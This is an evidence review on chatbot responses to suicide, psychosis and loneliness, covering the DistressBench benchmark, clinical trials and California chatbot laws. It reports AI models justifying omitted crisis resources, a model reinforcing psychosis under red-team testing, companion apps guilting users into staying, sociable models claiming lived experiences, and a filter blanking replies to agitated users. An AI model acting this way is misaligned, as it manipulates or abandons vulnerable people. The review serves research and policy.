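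This evidence probably applies to chatbots better than most, because the students answered a questionnaire rather than a skilled interviewer. But it covers only asking about suicide. Students who said yes had adults nearby at school, while a chatbot's developer has to decide in advance what the chatbot should do when a user says yes. The user's answer also affects which referral makes sense. Someone who writes "I can't do this any more" may be worn out by a job or may intend to die tonight, and needs an emergency service only in the second case.

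Clinicians often follow the question with a safety plan, a short list they write with the patient. It covers the patient's warning signs, things they can do alone until the urge passes, people who can distract or help them, professionals to call, and ways to put lethal means out of reach. Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care*, studied 1,640 suicidal patients in the emergency departments of US veterans' hospitals. Over six months, 3.0% of patients who made a plan and received follow-up calls showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% of those given usual care. The researchers did not randomly assign patients, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and some of the benefit may have come from the calls rather than the plan.

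A chatbot could write a safety plan with a user in a few minutes, but an ordinary chatbot would not phone the user two days later. Much of the plan is a list of other people to contact, so the evidence on safety planning does not support keeping a suicidal person in conversation with the chatbot alone.

It is less clear whether people act on a referral they see on a screen. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) studied users of Koko, a peer-support app, whose posts software had flagged as signs of a crisis. Only about one in five said they were very likely to use the crisis services the app showed them. Common reasons for not using them were that people just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense. Users randomly assigned to also receive a short automated exchange that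 addressed such reasons were 23% more likely to report using a crisis service. Fewer than half of the participants answered the follow-up, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Of these studies, the Koko trial is the closest to a chatbot, and its results favour a referral accompanied by some conversation over a phone number alone. But *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) reports that Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line, a US counselling service, has noted that it is uncertain who follows through on chatbots' referrals and whether the handover works.

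### What the missing referrals in DistressBench were

Voss writes that in about 35% of test conversations, models recognised that a user was suicidal but did not direct them to a hotline. The study behind this figure found something narrower, but press reports in October 2026 gave the impression that chatbots make no referral in about a third of crises.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm for Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and tests. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side, which was nearly always one or three messages long. Each conversation had its own rubric of 6 to 20 yes-or-no items, weighted by importance. An AI model drafted most of the rubrics, and the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted items and added 1,731 more. Three automated graders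 marked each model's final reply by majority vote.

Of the conversations in which a model met every item about recognising the crisis, a reported 35.3% ended with a reply that missed at least one item about resources. A reply could miss an item by giving only general advice to seek help when the clinician had specified a particular crisis service or safety step, or by leaving out a hotline that the chatbot had given two messages earlier.

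To see what these conversations contained, Rein and colleagues examined 200 of them, chosen at random:

| What the conversation contained | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|
| Encouragement to contact a person or service, anywhere | 94.5% |
| Encouragement to contact a person or service, in the final reply | 82.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service, anywhere | 77.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service, in the final reply | 58.5% |
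| Nothing adequate to the risk the user expressed | 8.0% |
| No route to human help at all | 5.5% |

If the sample is typical, about 2% of all recognised crises were among the 35.3% and had no route to human help at all, and about 3% had no route that fitted the risk. These estimates are rough, because an AI model did the first round of coding and a researcher independently coded only 20 of the 200. The estimates also exclude the roughly one third of conversations in which the model being tested did not meet every recognition item.

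A chatbot clearly fails when a user describes an immediate plan and it never mentions anyone who could help, but other cases are arguable. In 21% of the sampled conversations with several messages, the chatbot referred the user to help earlier but not in its final reply. Rein and colleagues count this as a failure because users experience the reply they actually receive. A clinician might reasonably think repeating a number the user has just turned down would only end the conversation. When the researchers gave credit for a referral anywhere in the conversation, the graders agreed less with clinicians, but those clinicians had been told to mark only the final reply.

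Some of the conversations are about loneliness, low self-worth or fear of death, where the need for a hotline is less obvious. The drafting model included an item about resources in every rubric, so the clinicians did not start by deciding whether a user needed a referral at all. But they could delete the item, and only 4 of the 718 conversations ended up without one, compared with 49 that had no item about disclaimers. This suggests that the clinicians wanted some kind of referral in nearly all of the conversations.

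Rein and colleagues showed 22 models their own failed replies beside replies that met the item the originals had missed, and asked which was better. The models usually chose their own. In 39.4% of the explanations about resources, they justified leaving the resource out. The models' choices have no clinical authority, and the researchers say their design cannot settle whose standard is correct.

The median model met 70.3% of the resource items by weight, but only 46.0% of the items on de-escalation, meaning practical steps to reduce the person's distress. (It met 8.3% of the items on disclaimers.) A developer who responded to the press reports by adding hotline numbers would not improve de-escalation, the larger gap in crisis support.

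A high score also doesn't guarantee a good reply. Three clinicians who rated whether they would send each reply hardly agreed, with a kappa of about 0.05. Rein and colleagues treat the link between their scores and overall clinical judgement as unproven. Longer replies also tended to score higher. The top model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, wrote a median of 747 words, which is a lot to read in a crisis, and correcting for length moved it from first place to seventh.

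### Contradict a delusion or explore it

Clinicians and developers broadly agree that a chatbot should not confirm a delusion. OpenAI's rule is to avoid affirming "ungrounded beliefs" that may relate to mental distress. A chatbot can follow that rule by contradicting the belief or by asking about it without taking a side.

OpenAI chose contradiction in its example of the user frightened by aircraft. The user, who has already sent many messages, writes that the aircraft are inserting thoughts as well as stealing them. The model's full reply proceeds roughly as follows:

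1. It thanks the user and acknowledges that they are scared and under stress.
2. It denies the belief: "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts."
3. It allows that what the user saw in the sky may still seem unexplained.
4. It offers grounding exercises, such as naming five things the user can see and breathing slowly.
5. It explains that stressed brains look for patterns and can make ordinary things feel hostile.
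6. It suggests a professional, a friend or a doctor, and gives the number of the US crisis line, 988.
7. It invites the user to keep talking and asks what feels most frightening.

Therapists who treat psychosis usually wait before challenging a patient's beliefs. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, in *Psychosis and schizophrenia in adults* (2014), recommends at least 16 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients learn to connect their thoughts, feelings and actions with their symptoms and re-examine the beliefs involved. A therapist would typically begin by asking what the person has noticed, how they arrived at their explanation and how sure they are, then discuss other explanations once there is some trust. If the therapist flatly contradicts the patient at the start, the patient may decide that the therapist is not listening or is part of the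 threat.

By this standard, much of the reply is sound. The model responds to the fear first, does not argue about the sighting, offers an ordinary explanation and ends with an open question. But the denial comes before any question, and the model never asks how the user came to believe in the aircraft.

The reply may also understate the problem. Psychiatrists regard the feeling that thoughts are being removed or inserted as a classic symptom of psychosis, and would want the user assessed promptly. The reply gives stress as the cause and suggests a doctor "if these thoughts keep scaring you". It includes no questions about whether the user is safe or feels they must act against whoever is flying the aircraft.

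There are still reasons for a chatbot to be blunter than a therapist. Therapists ask curious questions within a relationship that lasts for months, whereas a chatbot user may never come back. Someone who has written at length about aircraft may take ten more interested questions as a sign that the aircraft deserve investigation. A model trained to explore a user's beliefs could also start endorsing them because of sycophancy.

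Rein and colleagues collected 20 conversations, each about 40 exchanges long, in which testers tried to make Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fail. The testers labelled ten of them as reinforcing psychosis. These results are weak evidence of how often this happens to ordinary users, but they make the drift a realistic concern.

A chatbot should also flatly deny a belief only when the belief is impossible. When a user says his mother is spying on him, which could be true, it is more honest to explore the belief without endorsing it. The chatbot can admit that it has no way of knowing, ask what he has seen, and then ask about his fear and any thoughts of acting on it.

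The clinical evidence for the gentler approach is weaker than its standing in guidelines suggests. *Cognitive-behavioural therapy for the symptoms of schizophrenia* (Jauhar, McKenna and colleagues, 2014) pooled trials of the therapy and found a small benefit for symptoms such as delusions and hallucinations. The benefit almost disappeared in trials whose assessors did not know which patients had received the therapy. The trials tested a course of sessions with a therapist, so they cannot show what a single reply from a chatbot does.

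OpenAI reported that automated graders rated 92% of replies from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 as meeting the company's standard, up from 27% for the previous version, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and related problems. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. Neither figure measures whether frightened users were calmer or less convinced of their delusions afterwards.

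Some users with psychotic symptoms may get no answer. In DistressBench, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned an empty reply in 13.0% of attempts at conversations involving psychosis, 34.2% at those with escalating agitation, and 0.8% at those about planning a suicide. Rein and colleagues conclude that a filter was reacting to agitation rather than danger. They could not tell whether the filter came from Anthropic or from the service they used to reach the model, and people using Anthropic's own app may not encounter it. The next version, Fable 5.1, returned empty replies in 1.7% of all attempts, compared with 7.5% for Fable 5.

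### Keep a confidence or alert someone

A therapist who believes a patient is about to attempt suicide can break confidentiality to get help. OpenAI has gone part of the way towards the same practice, with different rules for different users:

| Situation | Whom OpenAI may alert | What that person receives |
|---|---|---|
| Possible serious self-harm by a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's | The parent | A notification, without access to the chats by default |
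| Serious risk of self-harm by an adult who has named a trusted contact | The contact | A brief message, without chat details |
| Serious risk of self-harm by an adult who has named nobody | Nobody | Nothing |
| Imminent and credible threat to other people | The police | A report of the threat |

OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) gives the rules for parents, and its *Our commitment to community safety* gives those for threats to others. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI explained that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

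OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how the adult version works. A user names another adult in the settings, and that person has a week to accept. If software later detects signs of serious risk, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If the reviewers find the case concerning, the contact receives a message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way and encouraging them to check in. The warning lets users reach out first, though some may write more guardedly afterwards.

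The clinical case for this design is that contact with other people protects against suicide. Suicide-prevention experts who spoke to NPR for *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) saw some benefit in the design. In focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or attempts wanted to choose a contact in advance, while thinking clearly. But Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide-prevention clinic, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. Those who have never told anyone may be reluctant to sign up, as Sophie Rottenberg, who confided only in ChatGPT, might have been.

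People also have to know the feature exists. An NPR producer who opened a new account saw no mention of it, and when she asked, ChatGPT's voice mode at first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature was not yet available by voice and that adoption had been "good", but gave no numbers. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University said it would be ideal to offer the feature to every user before an emergency.

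ChatGPT's parental alerts did badly in the one outside test with published results. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, found that testers received no alerts after explicitly discussing suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that the system sent only two alerts across 450 prompts, and that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

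Two alerts from 450 prompts is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the prompts deserved one. The lack of alerts after explicit disclosures is more worrying, because parents who have linked an account may assume their child is safe if they hear nothing. An outside tester cannot tell whether the software missed the risk, a reviewer dismissed it or the accounts were not properly connected. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing how many cases the software flags, how many the reviewers confirm and how long the reviews take.

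Human review is a bottleneck. NPR estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT, or about 6,000 an hour. Only users with a parent or contact to notify would need this kind of review, but a small team with a one-hour target still depends on software to screen out most conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up. Making the software more sensitive would lengthen the queue and, because true emergencies are rare, produce many false alarms.

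Human review also means that strangers read some of the most private things people write. Al-Sibai reported that the public reacted angrily when OpenAI disclosed that it scanned conversations and might report threats against others to the police. Some people may stop confiding in ChatGPT as a result.

OpenAI's safety summaries let ChatGPT take earlier signs of risk into account in later conversations without alerting another person. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes them as short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about those signs. If a user talks on Monday about wanting to die and on Wednesday asks an ambiguous question about medicines, ChatGPT can use Monday's note when it answers. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when the system should write a note and how long ChatGPT should consider it. The company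 keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

In OpenAI's internal tests across several conversations, the summaries increased safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so the 39% increase could be from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could make ChatGPT treat a harmless question as a warning sign.

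The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. They leave out a delusion that grows over weeks of separate chats unless the user also seems likely to hurt themselves or someone else, even though two of the people suing OpenAI say their psychosis developed over months of conversation.

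## How warm and human should a chatbot be?

Developers decide how friendly a chatbot sounds, how much it remembers and how much it acts like a person. These choices affect every conversation, and most conversations never become emergencies. A warm manner may help people open up and come back, but it may also make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot. Experts disagree about which effect matters more.

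The case for warmth rests on Psychiatrist B's worry about cold replies and on how hard people find it to confide in each other. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked almost 1,900 people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. Depending on the study, 63% to 76% chose the AI. These people expected slightly less emotional support from it than from a person, but far less judgement.

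Critics agree that warmth is pleasant but doubt it does lasting good. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, point out that developers usually train models on people's preferences in single conversations, which is when a friendly manner appeals most. Vaile Wright expresses the same doubt in warning that validation is not therapy.

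Some companion apps go well beyond friendliness. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes chatbots that seem to need the user to check on them every day. An audit summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) found that five of six major companion apps used tactics such as guilt when users tried to say goodbye, which kept them engaged for longer. A developer can give up such tactics and still make a warm chatbot. It is harder to know how ordinary friendliness, a humanlike voice and a good memory affect people over time.

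### The OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the first large trials, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people, aged 40 on average, to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a way of talking to it (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, emotionally engaging voice) and a type of conversation. Some people got a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, some got an impersonal prompt, and the rest talked about whatever they liked.

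The main measures were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence (distress at being without the chatbot and a feeling of needing it) and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences). The table shows the differences in three of these scores at the end, adjusted for people's starting scores. Negative differences are improvements.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Dependence | Problematic use | Did chance decide who was in which group? |
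|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice against text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 | Yes |
| Engaging voice against text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 | Yes |
| Personal against open topics | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 | Yes |
| More time per day against less | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 | No |

The first three rows show that a more human voice did not make people more dependent, and that personal conversations left people very slightly lonelier but less dependent. These differences are all small for scales that run from 1 to 4 or 5.

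Even these rows don't show the pure effects of random assignment, because Fang and colleagues also adjusted for how long people talked, which the voices affected. People spent 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Since longer use went with worse scores, the adjustment makes the voices look better than a simple comparison of the groups would.

The last row shows the finding that critics of chatbots often cite. People who talked for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and spent less time with other people. But they chose how long to talk. Someone whose partner leaves in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for loneliness at the start of the study would not correct for this. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) sets out the two research questions that the team registered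 in advance, which concerned voice and topic rather than time.

Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across all groups. Fang and colleagues warn that the season or the holidays could explain both changes, because the trial had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot.

### Turning warmth up and down

Kirk and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested warmth more directly. They found a pattern in Llama 3.1's internal activity, called a steering vector, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They added or subtracted it in measured amounts to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal at −1 to intensely sociable at +1. The sociable versions joked, expressed emotion, claimed to have lived experiences and disclosed more about themselves over time.

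The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether each person discussed emotional topics or government policy, and whether the model could remember earlier chats.

People who used the sociable versions found them more engaging, but the advantage shrank from 11 points out of 100 in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Their attachment faded less. Compared with people who used the cold versions, they were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, felt 10 points better understood and were 6 points more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Whether the model was sociable or cold made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being. The trial was large enough to rule out all but a very small average effect on emotional health over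 the month.

Attachment peaked at the +0.5 warmth setting and was lower at +1. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 sat at about +0.3, so commercial chatbots were already close to that peak.

Memory mattered much less than either side of the dispute might expect. Participants clearly noticed whether the model remembered them, but memory had almost no effect on attachment or well-being. It did make people see the model as slightly more of a friend. The study covered only four weeks of short chats, so it cannot show what happens when a chatbot remembers what someone has confided over years.

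Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they compare to the early stages of dependency. They found it in 23% of participants. The sociable versions produced about one extra case for every 23 people who used them instead of the cold ones, which would be a lot of people on a service with hundreds of millions of users. But they inferred the pattern from trends in a few ratings over a month, and it is not a diagnosis. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access.

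The two trials' results seem to conflict, since an engaging voice did not increase dependence in the first, but a sociable manner increased attachment in the second. One plausible reason is that the models were humanlike in different ways. ChatGPT's engaging voice was expressive and responsive, whereas the sociable Llama claimed experiences it had never had and acted as if it were invested in the user. If so, a developer could keep a kind tone and drop those pretences. Neither trial tested this, because Kirk and colleagues changed all the traits together.

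### Whom people turn to next

A chatbot might also change whom people want to confide in. Shi and colleagues asked people whether they preferred an AI or a human listener, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the next. The researchers told both the AI and the human listeners, who were strangers, to be supportive.

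People rated the AI above the human listeners on empathy and enjoyment only if they had asked for an AI. An automated grader scored the AI's replies as equally empathic whether or not people had asked for one, so the difference lay in how people received the replies. A warm reply from a chatbot may therefore do little for someone who wanted to talk to a person.

Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that using AI for support leads people to choose it again. The sizes of their groups, however, also reveal what people wanted at the start:

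| Whom they talked to | Preferred an AI before | Preferred an AI after |
|---|---|---|
| An AI (529 people) | 68% | 70% |
| A person (415 people) | 62% | 46% |

Most of the gap came from people who talked to a stranger for five minutes and then moved towards choosing a person, probably because they had found the stranger much less judgemental than they expected. Fear of judgement draws people to chatbots, and the conversation reduced that fear.

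The OpenAI and MIT trial gives more reason for concern about longer use. Shi and colleagues reanalysed data from its 981 participants and found that a month of daily conversations shifted preferences towards AI and away from people, but only in the group assigned personal topics. That group had also scored lower on dependence than people who could talk about anything. A chatbot can therefore change whom someone turns to without making them miss it when it is unavailable, so a company that measures only dependence would not notice this shift.

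### Companion apps and loneliness

Neither of the large trials compared daily chatbot use with a randomly assigned group who did something else. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises a smaller trial that did, in which researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion made no overall difference to loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. The trial is too small to rule out modest effects in either direction, but it counts against the claims that companions cure loneliness and that they are inherently addictive.

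Studies of people who already use companion apps are less reassuring, though harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users spent less time with people. The researchers adjusted statistically for the 63% who did not return, but users chose this companionship themselves, and some may have kept using the app because their friendships were already fading.

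One-time surveys of AI companion use have produced conflicting results. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older adults in Guangzhou who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who did not, but that among the users, the more emotionally dependent were lonelier. A large Japanese survey cited in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* linked companion use to higher well-being, most strongly in lonely people. These results could all be true if AI companions comfort some people, attract others who are already unhappy and displace friends for a few, but such surveys cannot distinguish these groups.

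### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Some lawmakers and commentators want chatbots to interrupt users with reminders that they are talking to a machine. Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argued against this in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in early 2026. They think repeated reminders may fail and may harm the most isolated users.

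Laestadius and Campos-Castillo first dispute the idea that people become attached to a chatbot because they forget it is not human. Laestadius told reporters that "the evidence does not currently support this idea", according to The Independent. Campos-Castillo added that young people may confide in a chatbot because it will not tease them or turn their school against them. Reminding them that it is not human could encourage more intimate disclosures, which the law does not protect as it would a conversation with a doctor or lawyer (WUWM (2026)).

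The researchers also fear that a reminder will deepen the distress of someone who has nobody else. In the most extreme case, a user may come to see dying as a way to join the chatbot. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports that a young person who died by suicide had expressed this wish in a final message. The researchers expect the danger to depend on the subject of the conversation, and they consider loneliness one of the riskier subjects.

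The first argument has reasonable support. Shi and colleagues told participants when their partner was an AI, and many preferred it partly because they expected no judgement. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, most participants believed AI was not conscious and thought of theirs as a tool, yet the sociable versions still increased attachment. The evidence of harm is much weaker. One final message shows that a person can wish to join a chatbot, but not that a reminder caused the wish. Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, had earlier studied the harms of emotional dependence on Replika, but a qualitative study cannot measure a reminder's effect.

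Before their paper appeared, an opinion article in Undark (2025) took the opposing view. It called for frequent reminders in emotionally sensitive conversations, instead of a single disclosure, so that users know the system has clear limits. Psychiatrist C, who marked down nearly every reply without such a statement, would probably agree. The British trial offers some support for this view. After a month with the sociable versions, participants were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious, while a single session had no such effect. A reminder might correct that belief even if it does nothing about attachment. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to find out what reminders do and how best to phrase them (Michigan State University, 2026).

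### Breaks, time limits and prompts to see friends

The case for break reminders and session limits rests largely on the link between heavy use and loneliness. A limit could help if long conversations displace time with friends, but if loneliness leads to long conversations, a limit would take something away from lonely people without making them less lonely. Developers also cannot use the OpenAI and MIT trial to decide where to set a limit. Its heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so a reminder after three hours would rarely have reached anyone.

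Prompts to see friends seem harmless and fit the clinical view that contact with people protects against suicide, but there is little evidence that they are enough. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the text version of ChatGPT mentioned the value of human connection in about 23% of its messages and suggested social activities in 15%. Both rates were higher than in the voice versions, yet people who used text did slightly worse on loneliness and dependence. The versions also differed in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts. The experiment with strangers suggests that arranging a conversation with someone may work better than recommending one.

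### What California requires

California turned several of these ideas into law in 2025 with SB 243. The law covers "companion chatbots", defined as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. That definition is broad enough to include a general-purpose chatbot, though it has some exceptions, such as customer-service bots. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) lists the duties SB 243 imposes. The main ones are below, with how a second law, SB 1119, affects each.

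| Duty under SB 243 | Users covered | Evidence for it | Under SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled | Everyone | Needs little, because the aim is honesty | Kept |
| Have a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, including crisis referrals | Everyone | Partial: the Koko trial favours a referral with some conversation | Kept |
| Remind users every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Known minors | Weak, and disputed | Deleted |

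An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required chatbots to give users of all ages the three-hour reminder that the chatbot is not human, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final version excluded adults. This spares isolated adults the risk Laestadius and Campos-Castillo describe, but teenagers still see the reminder, and Campos-Castillo's argument about teasing and school applies most directly to them.

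Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. The law bears Adam Raine's name, and OpenAI supported it, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) replaces the three-hour reminder with much tighter rules for under-18s from July 2027:

- Sessions last at most one hour and total use two hours a day, unless a parent changes the limits.
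- Memory of past conversations and push notifications are off by default.
- The chatbot repeats during long conversations that it is AI, in language suited to a child.
- Companies must take reasonable measures to stop it claiming emotions, flattering excessively, simulating romance or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support.

The deletion of the old reminder has no delayed start date, and California laws normally take effect on 1 January. Minors may therefore have neither the old reminder nor the new protections for the first half of 2027.

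The ban on chatbots claiming to have emotions has the best support in the trials, since such claims were among the traits that increased attachment. The only evidence for the time limits is the correlation with heavy use. The British trial offers little support for the rule on memory, although limiting attachment is not the rule's only purpose. For 16- and 17-year-olds, the law also addresses the risk that memory could weaken a chatbot's safeguards or reinforce risky topics. It still lets companies use earlier information to keep a child safe, which should allow OpenAI's safety summaries. Both large trials studied adults, so applying their results to a 13-year-old involves some guesswork.

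When a company finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the law requires it either to notify a linked parent, provided that would not put the child at risk of serious harm, or to connect the child directly to a crisis line. If the company learns from the conversations that a child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must notify a parent if practicable. Otherwise, it could choose the crisis line every time. The law is therefore less strict than Lecher's account, which says companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

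The law may also affect adults. A company that does not determine its users' ages must apply the child protections to everyone, and it can lift the default limits only for users it knows are adults. A lonely 50-year-old could therefore lose access after two hours because of a limit meant for children.

A separate bill to amend SB 243 stalled in August 2026, when it went to the legislature's inactive file (CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026)). New York passed its own companion-chatbot law before California did, and that law goes further because its three-hour reminders cover adults.

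From July 2027, SB 243 also requires companies to report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made, and the state will publish the data, according to Epstein Becker Green. These counts measure how chatbots respond, so a rise could mean that more users were in danger, that the software became more sensitive or that a company lowered its threshold for referrals.

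## Where does clinical expertise stop applying?

Companies consult clinicians about chatbots because clinicians have long experience of people in distress. But experience makes people's judgement reliable only in some kinds of work. In others it just makes them confident, and psychologists know a fair amount about what separates the two kinds.

### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein approached the question from opposite sides in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had studied fire commanders, who often notice that a house is about to collapse. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting bad intuitions, including his own in the Israeli army, where his confident assessments of officer candidates predicted almost nothing. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

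Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although they could not at first explain how. Researchers later found that a few of the cues the nurses used were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who had learned only from adults could have confidently misread those babies.

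Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands, so his hunches came true because he was infecting the patients. Psychologists use the term "wicked environment" for a setting where people learn false lessons from feedback.

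Sound and bad intuitions can feel equally certain, so a feeling of certainty does not help anyone tell them apart. According to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise develops only under particular conditions. Those conditions can hold for one part of a job and not another, so a clinician may be excellent at some tasks and little better than a beginner at others.

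### How far psychotherapy meets the conditions

One review that Kahneman and Klein cite lists clinical psychologists and psychiatrists, along with stockbrokers and court judges, among the professions whose experienced members judged poorly. The evidence goes back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' forecasts, mostly those of clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only some of the information the clinicians had.

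In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman argues that therapists can learn which words and tone will calm a patient down or win their trust, because they see at once how the patient reacts. He adds that they have little chance to learn which treatment suits which patient, because they seldom find out how patients fare in the long run.

Studies of therapists' results fit that account. In *Do Psychotherapists Improve with Time and Experience?*, Simon Goldberg and colleagues (2016) followed 170 therapists for about five years on average, during which they treated more than 6,500 patients. As the therapists gained experience, their patients' results became very slightly worse, although fewer patients dropped out early. Hannan, Lambert and colleagues (2005) asked therapists to predict which of 550 patients would end up worse than they had started. The therapists named three patients, only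 one of whom was among the 40 who got worse.

Some therapists consistently get better results than others, so therapeutic skill exists, but years of practice don't seem to produce it. Tracey, Wampold and colleagues, in *Expertise in Psychotherapy* (2014), blame the lack of good feedback. Hill and colleagues replied in 2017 that patients' outcomes, skill in the session and the respect of colleagues are all signs of expertise. Kahneman and Klein had already disagreed about standards in the same way, since Klein's field often identifies experts by asking their peers, while Kahneman's compares their judgements with the best available prediction. A developer who wants to know what will help users needs to judge expertise by outcomes.

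### What changes when clinicians judge a chatbot

The skill therapists have the best chance to learn is adjusting to a patient's reactions from moment to moment, but they cannot use it when scoring a transcript. Companies mostly ask them for general judgements about which kind of reply is best for which kind of person, and clinical practice is a poor way to learn to make those judgements.

Clinicians also have less information when they judge a chatbot conversation. In a consulting room, a psychiatrist can see that someone has not washed, hear how long they take to answer, and look up what happened the last time they stopped their medication. A message like "I'm fine, just tired" shows none of this. Text may have useful cues of its own, such as messages sent at four in the morning or a sudden change in how much someone writes, but few clinicians have had enough practice to learn them. Counsellors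 on text-based crisis lines have had that practice, and they at least see how the person responds, so their judgement of chatbot conversations probably deserves extra weight.

A chatbot conversation can also run for hours and resume the next day, whereas therapists usually see a patient for about an hour a week. Clinicians in most rating studies score single replies or short exchanges. They might approve each of 200 sympathetic answers about a user's neighbours, even if the whole conversation leaves him certain that the neighbours are plotting against him.

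Because a chatbot is always available, a reply that is harmless once can become harmful through repetition. A therapist who reassures an anxious patient during a session will not be there at midnight, so the patient has to find another way to cope. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder can ask a chatbot for reassurance 40 times in one night, and nobody has worked out how much reassurance a chatbot can safely give.

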